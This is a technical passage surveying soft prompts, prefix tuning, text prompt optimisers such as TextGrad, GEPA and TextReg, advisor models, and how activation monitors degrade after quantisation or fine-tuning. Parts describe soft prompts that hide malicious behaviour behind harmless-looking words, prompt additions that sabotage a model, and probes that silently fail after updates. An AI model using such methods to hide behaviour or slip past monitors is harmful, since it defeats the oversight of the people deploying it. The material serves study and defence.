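*Cartridges* (2025) revives the idea at a much larger scale, training a KV cache to stand in for a long document. A cache of about 0.6 gigabytes beat a LoRA adapter of the same size by 4.5 points on a translation benchmark.

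### A different prompt for every input

A fixed prompt has to work for every input. Levine and colleagues argued that this was too much for one prompt to do across 55 datasets, from film reviews to news summaries, so they trained a network to generate a new soft prompt for each input.

The input first goes through T5-base, a small frozen language model of about 110 million weights with its own trained soft prompt. T5-base produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token, so its output grows with the length of the message. The frozen main model, J1-Large, needs a prompt of fixed length, so a cross-attention layer converts the output using a fixed number of trained query vectors, 400 in the final version. The layer compares each query with T5-base's output for every token and uses the results to compute a weighted average of those outputs, which gives 400 vectors whatever the length of the message.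 Two more attention layers exchange information among the 400 vectors, and a trained matrix then expands each one from 768 numbers to the 4,096 that J1-Large uses.

The trained parts have about 25 million weights, and Levine and colleagues say they add about 0.3% to J1-Large's 7 billion. That figure excludes the frozen T5-base, which still has to stay in memory and run on every input. With T5-base included, the attachment has about 135 million weights, or 1.9% as many as J1-Large.

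The network learned to vary its prompts with the input. The average cosine distance between two prompts, where 0 means the same direction, was about 0.03 when their inputs came from the same dataset and used the same question format. It was 0.07 when the formats differed and 0.16 when the datasets differed.

How much this helped is less clear. After a tenth of the planned training, these were the average scores on development data:

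| Method | 100 vectors | 200 vectors | 300 vectors | 400 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each input | 62.0 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| One fixed prompt | 60.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 61.5 |
| Difference | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The fixed prompt was never more than 1.6 points behind the input-dependent version, and at length 400 it had about a fifteenth as many trained parameters. Only the input-dependent version continued to half the planned training, so nobody knows how the fixed prompt would have scored with the same amount.

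The final system and T0++, the fine-tuned model with 11 billion weights, are best regarded as tied, with averages of 61.9 and 61.6. The final system scored lower than T0++ on summarisation, on turning structured data into text (50.7 against 57.9) and on finding answers in a passage (26.0 against 28.5). Its lead depends on IMDb film reviews, where the frozen model scored 95.9 and T0++ 75.7. Without that dataset, T0++ would have had the higher average. But Levine and colleagues also left out a topic dataset on which their system scored 98.8 and T0++ 33.3, because they suspected that T0++ had never trained on it.

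The researchers name three differences that complicate the comparison. Two favour T0++: it is larger, with a separate encoder and decoder, and its base model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for J1-Large. The third favours the frozen model, which had room for 1,648 tokens of input and output after its prompt, while T0++ accepted at most 1,024 tokens of input. To limit this advantage, the researchers dropped the few training examples too long for T0++.

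### Training a prompt with a classifier

A soft prompt can be trained without example replies if a classifier can recognise the desired quality, such as politeness. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method with GPT-2 Large. The model continues a sentence, the classifier scores the continuation, and the gradient of that score is used to update the prompt.

The obstacle is that choosing a token breaks the chain of gradients. A tiny change in the logits usually leaves the chosen token the same, so the gradient is zero. Ajwani and colleagues instead divide the logits by a small number τ before the softmax and mix the embeddings in the resulting proportions:

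embedding = Σ softmax(logits / τ) × (embedding of each token)

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and τ at 0.1, the first token gets 99.995% of the weight, so the mixture is almost exactly that token's embedding but still changes smoothly with the logits. The classifier has to use the same vocabulary as the generator because both receive the same mixture.

A prompt trained only on the classifier's loss soon made the model produce nonsense. The researchers therefore added a second loss, with a weight of 0.15, that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those it gives without the prompt. On film reviews, this cut perplexity from 60 to 25.

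Training the prompt took only 480 sentence openings, which GPT-4 wrote. Training the classifier took far more data, from 4,000 labelled texts for toxicity to 96,000 for formality, so the method saves labelling work only when a classifier is already available. The table shows the share of outputs with the intended style.

| Method | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Formality | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
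| GPT-2 Large | 29% | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-2 Large, best of three | 54% | 70% | 41% | 60% |
| GeDi | 70% | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| Trained prompt | 61% | 57% | 82% | 59% |
| Trained prompt, best of three | 93% | 92% | 89% | 79% |

The strong results in the last row depend on generating three texts and keeping one. With a single attempt, GeDi scored higher on style than the trained prompt on three of the four tasks, although GeDi's text was much less fluent. On Yelp reviews, the best of three texts from the unmodified model beat a single text from the trained prompt.

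Ajwani and colleagues write that they picked the best text by fluency and variety, so the size of the jump to 93% is puzzling. If each film review has a 61% chance of being in the right style, at least one of three will be in that style 94% of the time. The reported figure is close to what they would have got by selecting for style.

They also trained prompts on 4,800 more general openings, which they call out-of-domain because they don't resemble the classifier's training data. The prompts still worked, and longer ones worked better. But the test openings were of the same general kind as the training openings, so these results are little evidence of how well a trained prompt would work on different kinds of input.

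### Training prefixes for several attributes together

A prefix trained on polite replies learns to make them more likely, but it may learn mostly how customer-service replies sound. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, train one prefix per attribute at the same time and add a loss that depends on the contrast between them:

L = 0.8 × L_text + 0.2 × L_contrast, where L_contrast = −log [ p(x | y) / Σ p(x | y′) ]

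Here p(x | y) is the probability of training text x under the prefix for its own label y, and the sum covers every prefix. L_text is the ordinary next-token loss. If a polite reply is three times as probable under the polite prefix as under the rude one, the fraction is 3/4 and the contrast loss is 0.29. If both prefixes make it equally probable, the contrast loss is 0.69. Training can lower this loss by making the reply more likely under the polite prefix or less likely under the rude one. Unlike GeDi, which makes the same comparison while the model is writing, this method makes it only in training, so replies take little longer than usual to generate.

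| Target, on GPT-2 medium | Prefixes trained separately | Prefixes trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 65.1% | 79.9% |
| Positive sentiment | 75.5% | 83.3% |
| Four news topics | 85.5% | 91.6% |
| Fourteen encyclopedia topics | 56.5% | 90.3% |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 51.7% | 21.7% |

Training the prefixes together helped most with toxicity, where a model has to learn what to avoid, and with the fourteen topics, which are easier to confuse. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) later found smaller gains, from 71.9% to 78.7% on sentiment and from 84.8% to 85.8% on topic.

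Qian and colleagues got usable control from 24 examples per attribute, including a control score of 81.5% on news topics, but perplexity on those topics more than doubled. When people compared sentiment-controlled texts from four methods, they chose the prefix's text as the best match for the sentiment 34% of the time and text from a plain written instruction 29%. They chose the instruction's text as the best written 38% of the time and the prefix's 22%.

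To control sentiment and topic at once, engineers can join a sentiment prefix and a topic prefix in either order. When the target sentiment was negative, 66.0% of texts had the right sentiment and 64.9% the right topic, so at most 64.9% had both. Training the two sets of prefixes jointly raised these figures to 81.2% and 76.9%, but perplexity rose from 18 to 41.

### Whether fewer trained numbers generalise better

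Lester and colleagues argued in 2021 that a soft prompt might do better than a fine-tuned model on unfamiliar text, because it has too few numbers to memorise many quirks of its training data. They tested this by training on questions about Wikipedia passages and evaluating on questions from other sources.

| Test questions from | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
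| Biomedical papers | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| School exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| Wikipedia (RE) | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| Wikipedia (DROP) | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The gain on textbooks is large, but the other five differences average −0.1. Lester and colleagues suggest that prompts help more when the domain changes more, which fits the results on textbooks and one of the Wikipedia sets but not those on films. In a second test, on detecting paraphrases, the soft prompt's advantage in accuracy was 3.2 points when transferring from one dataset to another and 0.5 points in the opposite direction.

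Li and Liang compared attachments of different sizes, so their results allow a better test of the claim. GPT-2 medium learned to describe facts about nine categories, such as monuments, and was then tested on five new ones. The scores are BLEU.

| Trained part | Share of weights | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| Top two layers of the model | 2 layers of 24 | 53.6 | 18.9 |
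| Large adapters | 3% | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| Small adapters | 0.1% | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Prefix | 0.1% | 62.9 | 45.6 |

On new categories, large adapters beat small ones, and retraining all the layers beat retraining only two, so training fewer numbers doesn't explain why some methods did better. The three best methods all leave the original weights unchanged, but the advantage of doing so may depend on the size of the model. On GPT-2 large, the prefix's lead over full fine-tuning on new categories shrank from 17.9 points to 4.6.

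There is little recent evidence on this question. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of ways to adapt models, rates soft prompts positively for generalisation, but the study it cites is still the one by Lester and colleagues.

The image experiments in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, come closest to an update. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, on 20 specialised collections such as aerial photographs and medical scans. Soft prompts of one to three vectors averaged 14.2 out of 100, the same as the best LoRA adapter, which had 174.6 million trained weights. The results varied widely by type of image. LoRA scored 20.2 on aerial images and the soft prompts 9.0, while the soft prompts led on sports by 13.8 to 9.6. LoRA improved as its rank grew to 64 and got worse only at 128,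 so the smallest adapter wasn't the best here either.

With the same LoRA adapter left on, the model's accuracy on general questions about images fell by 35%. The soft prompt caused no loss, but the researchers had removed it for this test. Engineers can switch off an adapter just as easily if they keep it separate from the model's weights. The comparison is useful to a company that merges its adapters into the weights or can't tell in advance which requests need them.

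The researchers trained each soft prompt on images from the collection they later tested it on, which is an easier test than a change of domain. Even so, some gains disappeared when they repeated the procedure on Gemma-4-12B, choosing settings using a few images held out from the ten in each collection. The soft prompts beat the unmodified model by an average of 11.0 points on the held-out images but by only 0.8 on the full test sets. In three of the eight collections included in the average, a gain on the held-out images became a loss on the full test set. Prompt length also mattered, and on one collection an eight-vector prompt lowered Qwen's score from 27.6 to 5.9.

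A soft prompt can also make a model worse at a task it already does fairly well, as happened with a frozen robot-control model. On two kitchen tasks where the model succeeded only 5% of the time, soft prompts trained on ten demonstrations raised success to 23% and 32%, about as good as LoRA. On opening a drawer, which the model could already do 30% of the time, the soft prompt lowered success to 22%, although it fitted the ten demonstrations well. LoRA raised success on the drawer task to between 67% and 78%, and a soft prompt whose training was stopped early reached 45%. The researchers conclude that the prompt overrides what the model would have done, which helps only if the model was doing badly. Today's assistants already handle most billing questions well, so the supplier should always compare a soft prompt with no prompt.

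### Trying to read a soft prompt

People can read a written prompt and object to it, but a soft prompt is a table of numbers. The obvious way to interpret it is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is nearest. When Lester and colleagues did this, the words nearest a single vector often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequences didn't form readable instructions.

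The nearest words can also be flatly misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for five classification tasks while pulling each prompt towards an unrelated text:

loss = task loss + 0.01 × (squared distance to the unrelated text's embeddings, per vector)

The researchers chose 62 texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences from the web. On four of the five tasks, the prompt's nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94%, and accuracy fell by no more than 2%. A prompt could make the model judge the sentiment of film reviews even when its nearest words were instructions for something else. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts.

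For example, suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "polite" at (0, 0) and "rude" at (10, 0). Any vector whose first number is below 5 is closest to "polite", whether it is (1, 0) or (1, 80). But the frozen model can also respond to the second number, so these two vectors can affect it differently. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so they can differ in many more ways and still have the same nearest word.

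Khashabi and colleagues deliberately produced misleading prompts, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them. But because such prompts are possible, the fact that a prompt reads as harmless doesn't prove that it is harmless. They warn that an attacker could hide a malicious prompt behind innocent words, which matters to anyone who downloads someone else's soft prompt.

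Asking the model what its prompt means hasn't worked much better. In the image experiments, the model tended to describe the trained vectors as the space they had started from. The researchers did better by having the model describe images with the soft prompt switched on, then condensing those descriptions into a written instruction. That instruction scored 12.5, but the same procedure scored 12.2 without the soft prompt, so very little of the text came from the vectors. The supplier has to judge a soft prompt by the replies it produces, including replies to messages unrelated to its training examples.

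## Learning a prompt as text

Text prompt optimisation automates the search for a better prompt, and a company can use it even if it can only send text to the model. Suppose the electricity supplier starts with "Answer the customer politely" and has 100 past messages and a judge that scores each reply. Software runs the prompt on a few of the messages. A second language model reads the replies and scores, describes what went wrong (for example, two replies apologised without explaining the bill) and rewrites the prompt to fix it. The software tests the new prompt on messages set aside for this purpose, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats the process.

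People can read the resulting prompt, but they can't always tell what it will do. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, ran this kind of search in reverse, looking for additions to a prompt that lowered a model's score without contradicting its task. Adding irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer.

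### How TextGrad and GEPA choose rewrites

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, borrow the vocabulary of gradients for this loop, although it involves no calculus. Each update takes two steps:

criticism = model(prompt, reply, evaluation of the reply)

new prompt = model(prompt, criticism)

In the TextGrad experiments, GPT-4o wrote the criticisms and the weaker GPT-3.5 answered the questions. In each of 12 rounds, TextGrad joined together the criticisms from three training examples. After each round, it tested the new prompt on a validation set and kept it only if accuracy had improved.

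On an object-counting task, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The original instruction to GPT-3.5 was to think step by step, and the final one was to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and check the total. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 81.1% on school mathematics and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words, but a rival method that adds worked examples to the prompt did equally well on those two tasks.

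TextGrad keeps only one prompt at a time, so it can use its whole budget refining an approach that has stopped improving. Agrawal and colleagues' GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and records how each one scores on every validation example. Suppose the pool has three prompts and the validation set has four messages. Prompt A succeeds on messages 1, 2 and 3, prompt B on 1 and 2, and prompt C only on 4, which is in Welsh. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every message and better on one. It then randomly picks a prompt to rewrite, with probability proportional to the number of messages on which that prompt has the best score, so it picks A 75% of the time and C 25%. A search that always rewrote the prompt with the best average score would never build on C, the only prompt that succeeds on the Welsh message.

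GEPA runs the chosen prompt on a small batch of training examples. The rewriting model then revises the prompt using the full record of each attempt, including any reasoning, along with written feedback such as a compiler's error message. If the rewritten prompt scores better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on the whole validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average.

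With everything else unchanged, this way of choosing raised Qwen3 8B's average on four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for choosing among the best four. The next table gives averages over six benchmarks. MIPROv2 is an optimiser that searches for instructions and worked examples together. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, used here to train a LoRA adapter instead of a prompt.

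| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not possible |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used an average of about 3,900, most of them for validation. GEPA learns more from each attempt because it uses a written account of what happened, while GRPO uses only a score. GRPO still did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

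### How optimised prompts overfit

The rewriting model receives individual failures, so it can write a rule for each one. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of software that checks citations, warns that this feedback can easily introduce details of the dataset into the prompt. If one customer in the supplier's training messages confused a smart meter with a thermostat, the prompt may gain a sentence about thermostats that is useless for nearly all other customers.

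Prompts also get longer. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), one model reviews another's tool use, and GEPA expanded the reviewer's prompt from 358 tokens to 1,599. Scores rose by 1.5 points in one test category and 2.8 in another. Over a million messages, the longer prompt would add about 1.2 billion input tokens. Agrawal and colleagues describe GEPA's prompts as compact relative to MIPROv2's, which contain worked examples and were up to 9.2 times as long.

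Small training sets make overfitting more likely. *MAGE* (2026) reports that with 30 training examples, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on 50 test questions, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. Failures that resembled each other had dominated the feedback and pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy. A fixed step-by-step prompt scored 70.0% without optimisation.

GEPA doesn't always fail this way. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), it raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 250 unseen mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from teaching the model the answer key's conventions, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. This was a single optimisation run, so another might have done better or worse.

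An optimiser can also damage instructions that don't affect the score. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) found that optimisers moved prompts away from a format restriction and towards open-ended reasoning, which did harm when output length was tightly limited. It also cites earlier work in which optimised prompts grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length. If the supplier's judge scores only politeness, nothing in the loop protects the instruction not to discuss legal proceedings.

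### TextReg's remedy

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, propose a measure of how wasteful a prompt is:

inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)

A rule's scope is the share of inputs it is relevant to, from 0 to 1. In a counting task, "count tomatoes as vegetables" has a narrow scope, while "list each item before counting" applies to every question. A prompt's inefficiency is its length in tokens multiplied by one minus the average scope of its rules. A 40-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 4. If it grows to 350 tokens and its average scope falls to 0.4, its inefficiency rises to 210.

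TextReg doesn't actually calculate this number, because nobody can measure scope directly. Instead, it adds three steps to TextGrad's loop:

- Before each rewrite, GPT-4o sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for particular cases and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. A running list records how often similar rules have come up, since a correction that keeps recurring is more likely to be general.
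- After each rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the previous one. If it is more than 20% longer, GPT-4o writes instructions for shortening it. If its rules seem narrower, GPT-4o writes instructions for broadening them.
- The next rewrite follows both these instructions and the task corrections. If the two conflict and no wording satisfies both, the task correction takes priority.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also optimised prompts on one set of school mathematics problems and tested them on two others, SVAMP and MultiArith. The table gives average accuracies over four models, each with 8 billion weights or fewer. The plain prompt asks the model to think step by step. In the fourth column, TextGrad chose among eight rewrites at every step and used about as many GPT-4o calls as TextReg.

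| Test | Plain prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, equal calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deducing an order, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Deducing an order, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Tracking swaps, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Tracking swaps, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| SVAMP | 87.4% | 84.5% | not tested | 87.0% |
| MultiArith | 95.6% | 93.3% | not tested | 95.7% |

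TextReg beat ordinary TextGrad on every row, but its lead on the puzzles shrank by about two-thirds when TextGrad had the same number of calls. Compared with the plain prompt, TextReg helped a lot with tracking swaps, a little with deducing an order and not at all with arithmetic. Ordinary TextGrad did worse than the plain prompt on four of the six tests.

Prompt length alone doesn't explain the results. Over 12 rounds, TextGrad's prompts for the puzzles grew from 41 tokens to 351, and their accuracy with seven objects fell from 42.0% to 39.8% on two of the models. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens, with 47.0% accuracy. Prompts from a third method, REVOLVE, were shorter than TextReg's, at 131 tokens, but less accurate, at 43.9%.

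TextReg was somewhat less accurate than TextGrad on the original puzzles. With three objects, it scored 86.0% on tracking swaps, compared with 89.8% for TextGrad. Its advantage on the harder puzzles was also smaller with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, at 1.0 to 2.2 points, although that model already solved nearly all the swap puzzles.

### Individual answers that change

Average accuracy can hide how many answers change when a prompt is rewritten. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted how many test questions each optimised prompt fixed and how many it broke. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini over at most three rounds. The table shows five of their runs.

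| Task and model | Validation change, points | Test change, points | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay law, GPT-4o mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4.1 mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |

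Across the 17 runs that produced an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples. In the second hearsay run, the original instruction was simply to decide whether a statement was hearsay. GPT-5 turned it into a six-step procedure, which raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96% but added only one correct answer on the 49 test questions.

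Some of the gap between validation and test scores comes from choosing the best of several prompts. If three prompts would each get 70% of all possible questions right, and each is tested on a separate set of 25, the best of the three will score about 78% on average by luck alone. The effect is smaller here because all the prompts were tested on the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. Mitra and Mahmud also showed GPT-5 the validation examples that each rewrite had fixed or broken, so it could write rules for those examples.

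They tested how far this could go by giving an earlier version of their optimiser the test questions as feedback. Accuracy on hearsay law reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the test questions were hidden. Like a monitor's threshold, a learned prompt should have its final test on messages that were not used in the search.

Some answers change even when the prompt doesn't. With one unchanged prompt, the model solved four of 30 mathematics problems the first time and three the second. With another, its result changed on one of 42 instruction-following questions. Random variation this small is unlikely to explain the 17 changed answers in the first hearsay run. A company that already has customers may care more about the nine questions the model no longer answers correctly than about the average.

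### Guarantees from little data

Prompts do sometimes work well after a search that used only a few dozen examples, and Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, look for a mathematical reason. A search through all possible text could find a prompt that fits a small sample by luck. PAC-Bayes theory deals with this by demanding more evidence for prompts that were improbable before the search began. In its simplest form, for one chosen prompt, the guarantee is roughly

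true error ≤ training error + √[(−log P(prompt) + log(m/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of examples, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and P is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's wording. Madras and colleagues used this approach with prompts for detecting hate speech. After an introduction saying that such a prompt would follow, the model gave "Is this hate speech?" a probability of about one in 37 million, so −log P is 17.4. The prompt's training error was 13.1%, and with 160 examples and δ at 0.1, the formula guarantees a true error of at most 41%. A much longer prompt had a lower training error, 8.7%, but its −log P was 83.3, so the formula guarantees only that its true error is at most 62%.

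Madras and colleagues used a different version of the formula, and their best guarantee was an error of at most 46.8%. The prompt's error on test data was 11.2%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives an error of 50%, so the guarantee rules out very little, although earlier guarantees for so few examples were usually above 100% and ruled out nothing. Searching for the prompt with the best guarantee gave a lower test error than searching for accuracy alone (11.2% against 14.1%), but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Madras and colleagues tested one dataset and one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

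The guarantee holds only if the examples are independent draws from the same population as the inputs in use, so it doesn't cover the supplier's move from summer bills to winter power cuts, or Fu and colleagues' move from three objects to seven. Engineers must also fix P without looking at the examples that count as evidence. Under the paper's theorem, they can use some of the data to choose P, but then only the rest counts towards m. The guarantee is also about average error, which can stay low even when a prompt makes some previously correct answers wrong.

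The theory is therefore compatible with the experiments on overfitting, and both favour short, natural prompts over long lists of special cases. With 25 examples, as in Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay runs, the formula would add 68 points to the training error even for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", and far more for a six-step procedure.

### Training a model to write advice

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a small open model, which they call an Advisor Model, to read each input and write advice for a larger model, instead of searching for one fixed prompt. They can reach the larger model only through text. Levine and colleagues similarly trained a network to write a soft prompt for each input, but an Advisor Model's advice is ordinary text, so training it needs no gradients from the larger model.

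In each training step, the advisor writes several pieces of advice for the same input, and the larger model answers once with each. A program or a judge scores the answers, and GRPO makes advice more likely if its score was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. On tax questions the reward is 1 for a correct calculation and 0 for a wrong one. If three of eight pieces of advice lead to correct answers, the average is 0.375. Those three are 0.625 above it and the others 0.375 below. On programming tasks, where Asawa and colleagues wanted the model to finish in fewer steps, the reward was 0 for a failure and otherwise

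reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40

A correct fix in 20 steps therefore earned 0.75, and one in 10 steps earned 0.875.

Each piece of advice requires at least one call to the larger model. With 200 examples, 20 passes through them, and eight pieces of advice per example on each pass, training takes at least 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model such as GPT-5. They instead trained the advisor with cheaper models, then used it with more capable ones.

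| Task and advised model | Model alone | Untrained advisor | GEPA | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax accuracy, GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Translation score, GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| Programming steps (fewer is better), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | not tested | 14.4 |

The translations were from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. On the tax task, GPT-4.1 mini made a first attempt, the advisor commented on it, and GPT-4.1 mini revised its answer, so each answer took two calls to the larger model instead of one. On balance, the untrained advisor's comments made the answers worse. On the programming tasks, the untrained advisor saved steps but cut the share of problems solved from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the advisor brought the share back to 61.2%.

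The advisors also helped models that they hadn't trained with, including some from other companies:

| Task | New model | Alone | With the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax accuracy | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation score | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Translation score | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Programming steps | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Programming steps | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
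| Reviews of the preferred length (1 is perfect) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The paper's summary gives the reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro as 24.6%, but a fall from 31.7 steps to 26.3 is 17%. The 24.6% figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in training.

The test sets were small, with 25 tax returns, 50 translations and 49 programming problems. GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 points means four to five more correct returns. The percentages are consistent with five runs on each return, which would average out some of the model's randomness but not the luck of which returns were in the test. The returns also came from the easiest level of the benchmark. The result is good evidence that advice can help on this kind of problem, but how much it helps is uncertain.

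Advisors did best at learning preferences that nobody had written down. In one test, five named users each wanted reviews of a different length, from 10 words to 1,000. The advisor received only the user's name, the request and, in training, the score. It reached 0.94 out of 1 with GPT-4o mini, better than a fixed prompt that listed everyone's preference. With 100 users, the advisor scored 0.85, the fixed list 0.63 and GPT-4o mini alone 0.62. However, the advisor had learned these users' preferences in training, so the supplier couldn't expect it to predict what a new customer wants.

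Training the larger model directly still works better than using an advisor, when a company can do it. On translation, direct reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 31.2 to 42.4, while an advisor with 3 billion weights raised it to 39.0, about 70% of that gain. On ordinary mathematics problems, an advisor gave GPT-4o mini no significant improvement, probably because the advisor had no useful information to add.

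### Whether an advisor harms other work

Asawa and colleagues argue that advisors are robust because the larger model's weights never change. They tested two advisors, one trained on review length and one on how to present worked solutions to mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy was about the same as without an advisor. They also found no loss in performance when they used the review-length advisor with GPT-5 mini on MATH-500, Kalamang translation and a benchmark about running code.

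As with adapters, frozen weights don't guarantee this. An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's tax accuracy by 12.8 points even though the model's weights were frozen.

These were also fairly easy tests. A model can easily ignore a suggestion about review length when it is solving an equation. The worked-solutions advisor had trained on 400 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, so that benchmark was familiar to it. Advice is more likely to do harm on inputs that resemble the training task but need different treatment, such as a tax return under another year's rules. The researchers didn't report robustness tests for the tax, translation or programming advisors.

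All three benchmarks have answers that a program can check. They don't measure whether advice changes a model's tone or refusal rate, or leads it to ignore its standing instructions. They also don't include customers who try to manipulate the advisor. If the supplier trained an advisor to keep angry customers calm, it would need to test that advisor on messages about the lawsuit, including ones written to make the advisor recommend discussing the lawsuit.

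## Checking attached parts after the base model changes

An Advisor Model can help larger models it never trained with, because its advice is ordinary text. Probes, steering vectors, soft prompts and adapters are less portable because they depend on one model's internal numbers, which change whenever the weights do. The electricity supplier might store its model's weights at lower precision to save memory, add an adapter that improves the model's Welsh, or move to a newer version. After any of these changes, the lawsuit probe will still produce a score for every message, but the scores may no longer be reliable.

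### How a probe goes stale

An update can leave information in the hidden states but change the direction that encodes it. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Lawsuit messages cluster around (2, 0) and all others around (−2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) reads the first number. If engineers set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate, the probe catches 95% of lawsuit messages.

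Suppose an update rotates every hidden state by 60 degrees. The lawsuit cluster moves to (1, 1.73) and the other to (−1, −1.73). The clusters are as far apart as before, so a new probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) would work as well as the old one did before the update. But the old probe still uses only the first number, and the clusters are now half as far apart on that number.

| Rotation | AUC of the old probe | Recall at the old threshold | False positive rate at the old threshold |
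|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 95% | 1% |
| 30° | 0.993 | 92% | 2% |
| 60° | 0.921 | 75% | 9% |
| 90° | 0.500 | 37% | 37% |
| 120° | 0.079 | 9% | 75% |

After a 60-degree rotation, AUC has fallen by less than 0.08, but false alarms are nine times as common. After 120 degrees, the probe flags mostly the wrong messages. Later layers can undo a rotation, so the model's replies might look the same throughout, and reading them can't replace testing the probe.

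### Monitors after quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). Three each added a LoRA adapter, trained to follow general instructions, refuse unsafe requests or remove personal data. Another three merged those adapters into the weights, and one added a QLoRA adapter for refusals.

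One monitor flagged harmful requests, one flagged high-stakes requests, one flagged personal data, and the fourth, the refusal monitor, distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained each monitor at six layers and on five random samples of the training data, and counted each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and sample as one cell. Some quantised versions of Gemma weren't available, which left 2,520 cells.

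| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA adapter | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

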